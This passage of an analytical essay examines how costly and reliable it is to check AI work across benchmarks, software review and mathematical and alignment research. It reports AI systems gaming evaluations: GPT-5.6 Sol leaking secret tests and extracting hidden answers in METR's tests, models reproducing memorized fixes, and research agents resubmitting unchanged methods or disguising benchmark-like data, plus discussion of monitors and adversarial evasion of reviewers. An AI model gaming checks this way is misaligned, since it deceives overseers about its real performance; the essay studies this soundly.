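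Patwardhan and colleagues used these averages to estimate when AI help saves time. In their simplest scenario, a professional asks a model for the deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. If H is the time to do the task by hand, M the model's time, R the review time and w the chance that the model's work is good enough, then

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

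This is less than H only when w is greater than (M + R)/H. Models are so fast that M hardly matters, so the break-even success rate is almost exactly the checking ratio, about 27%. GPT-4o's deliverables beat the professional's 12.5% of the time, so using it would have made the work slower. GPT-5's did so 39% of the time, and using it would have made the work 1.12 times as fast, although the model alone was about 90 times as fast as a person.

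Review also accounts for nearly all of the cost. GPT-5 produced a deliverable for roughly 76 cents, and checking it cost $86. A better model's work would need fewer repairs, but if someone still reviewed every deliverable, the process would be at most about four times as fast as doing the work by hand.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer always recognizes inadequate work. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Both choices make AI help look better than it is. However, the calculation also assumes that every deliverable that loses to the professional's must be redone from scratch, which makes AI help look worse.

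### What agreement says about reliability

Agreement between two human graders averaged 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the person's, and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between two scores. Two graders who picked winners by coin flip would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is well above chance, but graders still often disagreed.

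Disagreement between graders limits how reliable they can be on average. When two graders disagree about which deliverable is better, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree 29% of the time, the average grader must be wrong at least 14.5% of the time, so average reliability can't be higher than about 85%, which is below the invented firm's cut-off of 90%.

The true figure could be much lower, because two graders can agree and both be wrong. If graders were equally skilled and made independent mistakes, 71% agreement would imply that each is right about 82% of the time, which is below the 90% cut-off. A majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time and pass the cut-off, but using three would raise the checking ratio to 0.81.

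Like the language models that rated O*NET tasks, people in the same profession probably make some of the same mistakes. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer in the original comparison, did particularly well on formatting and slide layout. If an attractive layout makes most graders overlook a wrong number, a third person grading the work will probably overlook it too.

Some disagreements may reflect taste rather than mistakes, since graders considered style and appearance as well as accuracy, and two competent people can prefer different slides. Their task was also harder than the one approval training requires, because choosing the better of two decent reports is harder than noticing that one of them is unusable. When other experts reviewed deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost, they called about 29% bad or catastrophic. In 23% of cases, they thought the model's version was better than the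 person's. Most of the rest were usable but weaker.

No one in the study used the deliverables and observed what happened. One retail executive reported that the tasks resembled revenue forecasts the executive used to prepare. Two graders can agree that a forecast is well constructed, but no one can tell whether it was accurate until the sales figures come in. For work like this, the graders' verdict is a proxy for the ground truth, and GDPval can't show how closely the two match.

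OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time. That is only five percentage points below the rate at which human experts agreed with each other, and the grader is much cheaper. But it matched experts less well on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to favour their own output. This is a serious weakness in a check that might be used to train similar models. The grader also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as lack of internet access. OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

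Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so if the pattern has continued, experts would agree less than 71% of the time about the work of current models.

### Faster verdicts from people who know the job

GDPval's experts spent almost two hours on a review. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) used a much quicker check on many more kinds of work. They collected more than 60,000 ratings of answers that 41 models gave to realistic examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks. The raters were recruited online and had at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation.

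Each rater read a scenario of about 150 words and five answers of up to 700 words, without being told that AI had written them. The rater then scored each answer from 1 to 9 from a hypothetical manager's perspective. A score of 7 ("minimally sufficient") meant that the answer met the task's minimum requirements and the manager could use it without edits. An answer as good as an average worker's scored 8, and a better one scored 9. 60% of answers scored at least 7, about half scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

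The 60% is the share of answers that someone familiar with the job thought a manager would accept on reading them, not the share of tasks that AI did correctly. Raters accepted almost the same share of answers to management tasks (56.0%) as to computing and mathematical tasks (55.6%), although a program can be tested by running it and a plan for reorganizing a department can't. Models may be equally good at both, at least when the answer is a short text, or raters may have been judging whether a management answer sounded sensible. This method can't distinguish between the two explanations.

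The check was certainly quick. Most people can read 700 words in about three minutes, and the raters estimated that the median task would take a person 2.75 hours. If checking required only reading, the ratio of checking time to task time would be about 0.02. However, Mertens and colleagues had to discard and replace about 43% of the data they first collected, because raters had failed attention tests, rushed, contradicted themselves or given nearly the same score to everything. Each example also generally had only one rater, so the study's data can't be used to calculate an agreement rate like GDPval's.

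### What a client would accept

People who pay for work judge it by whether they would accept it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is meant to apply this standard to 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and web games. Each project includes the freelancer's finished work. Clients had paid for most of the projects, and in those cases the finished work shows what a real client was willing to accept.

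Trained evaluators, not the original clients, compared each AI version with the freelancer's work and decided whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They instead collected three overall judgments and took the majority.

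An evaluation took an average of 11.4 minutes, while the projects had taken the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours. The checking ratio is about 0.007 for one evaluation and 0.02 for three, far below GDPval's 0.27. Most of the difference probably comes from the poor quality of the AI's work. At launch in October 2025, the best system succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Many deliverables were incomplete, and some files wouldn't open. Evaluators were told to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. They could reject an eight-second video almost immediately if the client had asked for eight minutes, but they would have to watch all of a good one before approving it.

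The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval, but two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time because both would reject nearly everything. When the evaluators instead compared two AI deliverables and could choose either one or a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance.

A better test of the evaluators is to re-examine their verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable that passed. Two of the researchers also checked 50 random projects and found no wrongly rejected deliverables. With a sample this small, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best system's score at the time.

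By July 2026 the best score had risen to 16.1% (Import AI, 2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved it, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Some of the rise comes from better software around the models, since the Center for AI Safety paired the newer ones with stronger tools (*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluations to take longer and agreement to fall as the work improved, so the launch figures of 11.4 minutes and 94.4% are a poor guide to checking today's systems.

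### How benchmarks select work that people can grade

All three studies left out work that would have been hard to grade. GDPval excluded tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, private data, specialist software or communication with other people. A reviewer from the relevant occupation also had to confirm that a colleague could complete each task from the material provided. The MIT team used GPT-5 to discard examples that needed information from outside the prompt or an output other than text.

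The Remote Labor Index goes furthest, because its rules exclude any category of work that takes time to evaluate, such as search engine optimization, where the client must wait to see whether a website rises in the rankings. Project management, recruiting and brand strategy are also missing, partly because the benchmark excludes work that needs a team or contact with a client. Of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork, a little over 40 were eligible and 23 were in the final set.

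A complete request makes work easier to check as well as to do. If a manager asks for "something on next year's budget", a reviewer has to work out what the manager wanted before judging the result. GDPval's experts considered 89% of the requests well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. They didn't report whether the shorter requests slowed grading, but a reviewer with the same short request would lack the same information. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained.

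Some of the missing work may be easy to check. The Remote Labor Index omits most writing because models could already do much of it, and back-end programming because evaluators couldn't view it in a web browser. Overall, the selection still probably lowers the measured ratios, since the rules remove work whose results take a long time to appear or whose aims are unclear, and keep work that a stranger can judge in one sitting.

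People in GDPval's 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year, but the 220 graded tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted, or about 14%. Nobody has timed experts checking the other 86%, which limits how far GDPval's ratio can be extended.

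## Software: the work thought easiest to check

Experts in the GDPval study needed nearly two hours to review a report or a spreadsheet. A programmer can often check a small program in seconds by running it, and both Wei and Karpathy consider code easy to verify. Software should therefore be the large, valuable field most likely to meet the cut-offs for cost, delay and reliability.

Programmers check code mainly by running automated tests and having a colleague read it. The tests take almost no effort to run but leave a lot unchecked. A colleague can catch some of what the tests miss but has limited time.

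### What a test establishes

An automated test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The *Research Update* (2025) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a function that extracts part of a text. One test runs the function to get the first three letters of "hello" and passes if it returns "hel". The programmers wrote 26 such tests covering ten kinds of input, including emoji that a computer stores as several characters.

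A function that passes all 26 tests gives the right answer on those inputs. It will probably work on similar ones too, unless someone wrote it to handle only the tested cases. The tests don't show whether a colleague could understand the code or whether it fits the rest of the system. They are also weak evidence of security, because an attacker will look for inputs the tester never thought of. Whether the code is easy to maintain may become clear only when someone has to change it a year later.

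SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, judges a model's fixes entirely by tests. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, where contributors propose changes, called pull requests, and the people who run the project, its maintainers, decide whether to merge them into the main version. Each problem gives the model a description of a fault and the code as it stood before a person fixed it. OpenAI explains that the model's fix then has to pass two sets of tests, which the model doesn't see. The first set failed before the human fix and passed afterwards, so it checks whether the fault is gone. The second set passed both before and after, so it checks whether the new code has broken anything that used to work.

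### Audits of the tests

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the bad problems from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

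In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one human fix corrected three faults. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

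OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions make a problem hard to pass, so a sample chosen this way will contain many of them. If none of the other 362 problems had such flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%, which is still higher than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated. The audit would probably have skipped problems whose tests accept wrong solutions, because those problems look easy.

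The audit also found that models could pass by using material memorized in training. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, so they had been trained on those problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it got the option from its memory of the project's release notes.

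OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision and confirmed that 200 were broken. Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, identified 249 as broken.

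This time the audit found some tests that rejected correct work and others that covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agents in only 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

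The 30% is probably too high for ordinary software work. The original programmers wrote these tests to confirm one particular change, often after long discussions with the maintainers, not to accept every correct solution. A company that writes tests for its own tasks can state what the tests require. A broken task also doesn't always give a wrong verdict, since even tests with low coverage correctly pass a complete fix.

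The audits show that reliable tests take a lot of work to prepare. OpenAI's engineers made more than 800 reviews of the 138 problems after three engineers had already approved each one. Running a test takes almost no effort, but making sure it tests the right thing can take more work than writing the program.

### What maintainers would merge

Even a sound test covers only part of what a project needs. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the original programmer's tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff read 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge.

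Four of the 15 submissions passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that submissions that passed would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a person needed for the whole task. These were rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code, and four submissions is a very small sample.

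In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 pull requests by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human fixes that their projects had merged years before. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. After this adjustment, the share of problems on which maintainers would merge a model's fix was still about 24 percentage points lower than the share on which the fix passed the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed.

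Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions, which better instructions to the model might fix. Others were for code that passed the tests but broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The maintainers also scored how close each pull request was to being acceptable. The gap was about the same size when METR counted every score above 80% as a success, so fussiness over final details doesn't explain the gap.

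METR assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the tests, which seems at odds with OpenAI's audit. When the maintainers looked at 31 failed pull requests covering 27 problems, they found good work on only one problem, though the 31 were not a random sample. This finding and the audit's can both be true, because a submission can fail a badly written test and also be bad. If the tests did reject more good work than METR assumed, the real gap would be smaller.

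How capable a model appears depends heavily on how its work is checked. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these problems, the horizon was about 50 minutes when its solutions were judged by tests and 8 minutes when they were judged by maintainers. METR warns that both numbers are unstable because the problems vary too little in length.

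The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after a first review. METR therefore doesn't claim that AI can't write code that maintainers would accept, and newer models may do much better. The maintainers' verdicts were not very reliable either. If all 47 human fixes were good enough, the maintainers wrongly rejected about a third of them. They lacked their usual automated tools, though, and standards may have changed since the projects merged those fixes.

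### When a model works to pass the test

The audits and merge studies mostly concern tests that were badly written or incomplete. A model can also cheat on a test. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

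The measured horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's submissions are the same in all three rows. An automatic score that accepted every pass would have given the highest figure. The lowest relies on people to have recognized the cheating, so it would be too high if they missed some. It could also be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut.

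Cheating of this kind can make a check that works well on ordinary programs unreliable once a developer trains a model to pass it. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 programming tasks and solves 500. The tests pass all 500 correct programs and 50 of the 500 faulty ones, so they classify 95% of the programs correctly. The developer then trains the model by rewarding it for passing the tests. On the tasks it can't solve, only faulty programs that pass earn a reward, so training makes those more common. If the model learns to pass the tests on 400 of those 500 tasks but solves no more than before, the same tests classify only 60% of the programs correctly, and 44% of the 900 programs that pass are faulty.

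These numbers are invented, and real training also teaches a model to solve more tasks properly. The outcome depends partly on whether a genuine solution or a shortcut is easier to find. Genuine solutions are by definition rare on the hardest tasks, so tests are least reliable on the work that people most need AI for.

### What happened to review when output doubled

Human reviewers could catch some of what the tests miss, but only if they have time to read the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

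By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
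| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved without comment roughly twice as many as before. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that received no written comment from a reviewer roughly quadrupled.

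The available measures of quality didn't get noticeably worse. The share of changes that the company later undid fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. One explanation is that the lost reviews had rarely caught anything important. Another is that these measures track the wrong things. He and colleagues point out that the measures can miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, and they interpret the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it, so results may differ at other firms.

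Evidence from open-source projects is less detailed but similar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and that code submitted by fleets of automated accounts received far fewer still. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

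Reviewers may therefore have time to check any one piece of work but not all of it. Twice as much code takes twice as long to review, unless reviewers read less carefully or use a machine to do the reading.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people expect to be able to supervise AI because checking work generally seems easier than doing it. AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that this intuition comes from a set of problems that computer scientists call NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check. But this doesn't show that checking is easier for problems outside NP, and Wentworth offers a counterexample.

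A task can be trivial to do even when no single method can check every possible solution. One example is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. A program that prints one word and ends is enough, and it is easy to check. But mathematicians have proved that no single method can correctly determine whether a program halts for every possible program.

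One person who replied to Wentworth argued that a customer doesn't need a method that can tell whether any given program halts. If someone submits a program that searches through every possible proof in ordinary arithmetic and stops only if it finds a contradiction, nobody can tell whether it halts just by running it for a while. But the customer can reject it and ask for a program that obviously halts. Another reply mentions a rule that would work for very simple programs, which is to accept only those with no loops and no functions that call themselves, since such a program can't run forever.

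That rule never accepts a bad program, but it rejects a vast number of good ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the work. Many websites don't let visitors post HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because it is hard to be sure that it's harmless. They offer a simpler formatting language instead, and visitors lose very little. But a bank couldn't refuse all software containing loops, because the software it needs contains them.

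Wentworth responded that checking is harder when the producer is an adversary trying to get a fault past the checker. An adversary looks for a submission that seems free of faults but isn't, so the checker has to be right about every possible submission, not just the usual ones. Asking for another submission can make this worse because it gives the adversary another attempt. If each faulty program has an independent 10% chance of getting past a reviewer, and the adversary can submit ten different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. Training can create the same problem without anyone having bad intentions, because rewarding a model for passing a test favors whatever passes, as in the example of the 1,000 tasks.

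The person who had suggested asking again replied that the checker can have help. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security flaw, but a flaw that someone has found is usually easy to confirm, if necessary by carrying out the attack. One AI system could therefore look for flaws in another's code, and people would only have to judge its reports. The commenter asked for an example of a flaw that stays hard to confirm even after being pointed out. Wentworth answered that a lack of known examples proves little, because people would mostly fail to notice them, and suggested looking at a contest for deliberately obscure programs. The commenter had already looked at entries to a similar contest, for innocent-looking programs with hidden misbehaviour, and had found the tricks fairly easy to recognize once they were pointed out. Another commenter objected that confirming one flaw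 after another never shows that none are left.

The software evidence supports Wentworth's critics when the question is whether a particular fault is real. OpenAI's automated filter flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and for every flagged task, the engineers' most common verdict was something other than "not broken". The engineers could read the filter's analysis, though they were supposed to form their own opinion first. METR's staff could also recognize GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in the cases they found.

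The evidence supports Wentworth on the question of whether any faults remain. Three engineers had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet the later audit found serious flaws in about 82 of the problems, even though nobody had been trying to deceive the engineers. The model METR tested did try to get around the tests, and METR has no count of the cheating it missed.

A developer who follows the proposal to reward only verifiable work could therefore include many small, clearly specified changes, if the tests are sound and the model can't access them. Security is a much weaker candidate because it requires software with no flaws anywhere. Large changes to a complicated system are also doubtful, since their effects on maintenance may take months to appear.

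To reject unclear work, someone also has to read it closely enough to notice that it is unclear. METR paid maintainers by the hour to review small changes, and they rejected at least half of those that had passed the tests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and by the end of the study nearly a third had no human review.

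## Research: checking a result and checking a direction

Suppose a medical team reports that a drug slows a disease. A statistician can recheck the team's arithmetic in an afternoon, but repeating the trial could take years and cost as much as the first one. We may never know whether the team should have studied a different disease. A developer who rewards only verifiable work would therefore have to leave out parts of a research project.

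The table orders research work roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Work | Usual check | Cost of the check | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer checks each step | Very low once the proof is in code | Minutes to days | The code may state the wrong theorem |
| Score on a fixed metric | Run the benchmark | Low once the benchmark exists | Hours | The metric is a proxy |
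| Empirical claim | Repeat the experiment | Often as much as the original | Months to years | A failed repeat can have several causes |
| Conceptual argument | Experts read it | Hours for each reader | Days to months | Experts disagree |
| Choice of what to study | Wait for the field to use the results | Little beyond waiting | Years to decades | Nobody sees what the alternative would have produced |

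### Proofs that a computer can check

Even the best experts can fail to verify a long proof by reading it. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees couldn't certify the whole proof, and Hales looked for a way to check it by computer (The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*).

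Lean is a programming language for checking proofs. A user writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug that makes one version accept a false proof is unlikely to be in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

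On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and most of the published results each took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

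A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that Lean hasn't checked, which are the majority (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)).

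Translating a proof into Lean used to take far longer than writing it. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, mathematician Floris van Doorn says that a one-page textbook proof could take days or weeks to translate, even when Lean already had all the concepts it needed. AI has made this much faster. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to translate and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. That is a checking ratio of 0.19 by elapsed time, though the ratio by amount of computation could be quite different.

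A finished Lean proof takes even less effort to check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Anthropic's Claude for about six weeks. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read, but two independent checkers accepted it, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3 (HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026)).

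### Why someone still has to read the theorem

Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. They write in Lean that for any number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2. They have left out the requirement that p and q be different, which is easy to miss. Since p and q can be the same prime, the statement means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might mistake it for a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes.

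A person therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it relies on. Experts had already done this for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement was part of Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their announcement, made a day after the proof's release, that they had full confidence in it. A new theorem with new definitions would need more human work, because nobody would have vetted the statement in advance.

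The code can also differ from the paper it comes with. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's written proof with its Lean code and finds that the paper sometimes claims more than the code proves, so the code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the work, still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)). But a mathematician who builds on the paper may be relying on steps that nobody has verified.

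Whether a result is new has to be checked separately from whether it is correct. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

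### Scores on a fixed metric

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, but some of it has a measurable score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed ways to train each fault out, and tried them.

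Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a score of zero. This makes it harder for a method to succeed by exploiting a weakness in one benchmark. Any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

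Each training run took about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program then scored the result. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, and they did so on all seven faults for which people had proposed one. The agents had an advantage, because the 28 human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results.

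It also favours them because an agent's reported result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only through random measurement error, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. To guard against this, the researchers also tested methods on a benchmark the agents never saw, and then in simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. The best methods reduced all ten faults on the hidden benchmark and nearly always did so in the conversations.

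A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent disguised training data that imitated a benchmark. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might escape detection more often.

People can check this research with little effort and within hours, but only after someone has built and validated the benchmarks. There are no benchmarks for faults that nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues describe their scores as proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

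### Repeating an experiment

An empirical claim can be checked by repeating the experiment. In machine learning this may only require rerunning the code with different random numbers, but in a laboratory it can be slow and expensive. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. After eight years, the team had completed 50 of the experiments, from 23 of the papers. When the original experiment had reported a positive effect as a number, the repeated effect was typically 85% smaller.

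Even then the verdict was uncertain. The original result may have been a fluke, or the second team may have handled the cells differently.

Asking experts which results will hold up is much cheaper. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) combined projects in which researchers bet on whether 103 findings from the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The market prices predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time. That accuracy is useful for deciding which experiments to repeat, but it is well below the invented firm's 90% cut-off for reliability.

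### Judging a whole paper

A proof or a benchmark score is usually only part of a research project. Someone also has to choose the experiments and interpret the results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

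The original authors were unusually well placed to judge because they had already worked on the same questions. An ordinary reviewer might miss faults that they noticed. But the authors may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail.

NeurIPS has twice measured how consistently ordinary reviewers judge papers. In 2014 the organizers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 26% of them. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that in both years, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the review process.

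Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of them. The actual committees disagreed on 23%, so they did better than chance. But if each paper had one right verdict, they were right on at most 88.5% of papers on average, by the same reasoning as for GDPval's graders.

Reviewers were better at recognizing bad papers than good ones. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, compared the papers' review scores with their citations seven years later. Among rejected papers, most of which had been published elsewhere or could be traced, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Among accepted papers, scores did not correlate with citations. Citations are only a proxy for a paper's value, but the result is discouraging for anyone who wants to reward a model for excellent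 research rather than for avoiding obvious faults.

Review is also becoming expensive relative to writing. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) cites an early automated system, The AI Scientist, that produced complete papers for under $15 each, though many of its experiments failed and the quality was limited. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, one hour of expert reading would cost more than ten times as much as such a paper.

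Checking research takes effort partly because of how researchers present their work. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that researchers turn a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into continuous prose, and every reviewer has to reconstruct the network. Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper, so that reviewers can check one link at a time. Authors would do this extra work once, and it might save every later reader time. Ma has built only a prototype, and outside mathematics a reviewer would still have to judge whether each piece of evidence supports its claim.

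### Carlsmith's argument about alignment research

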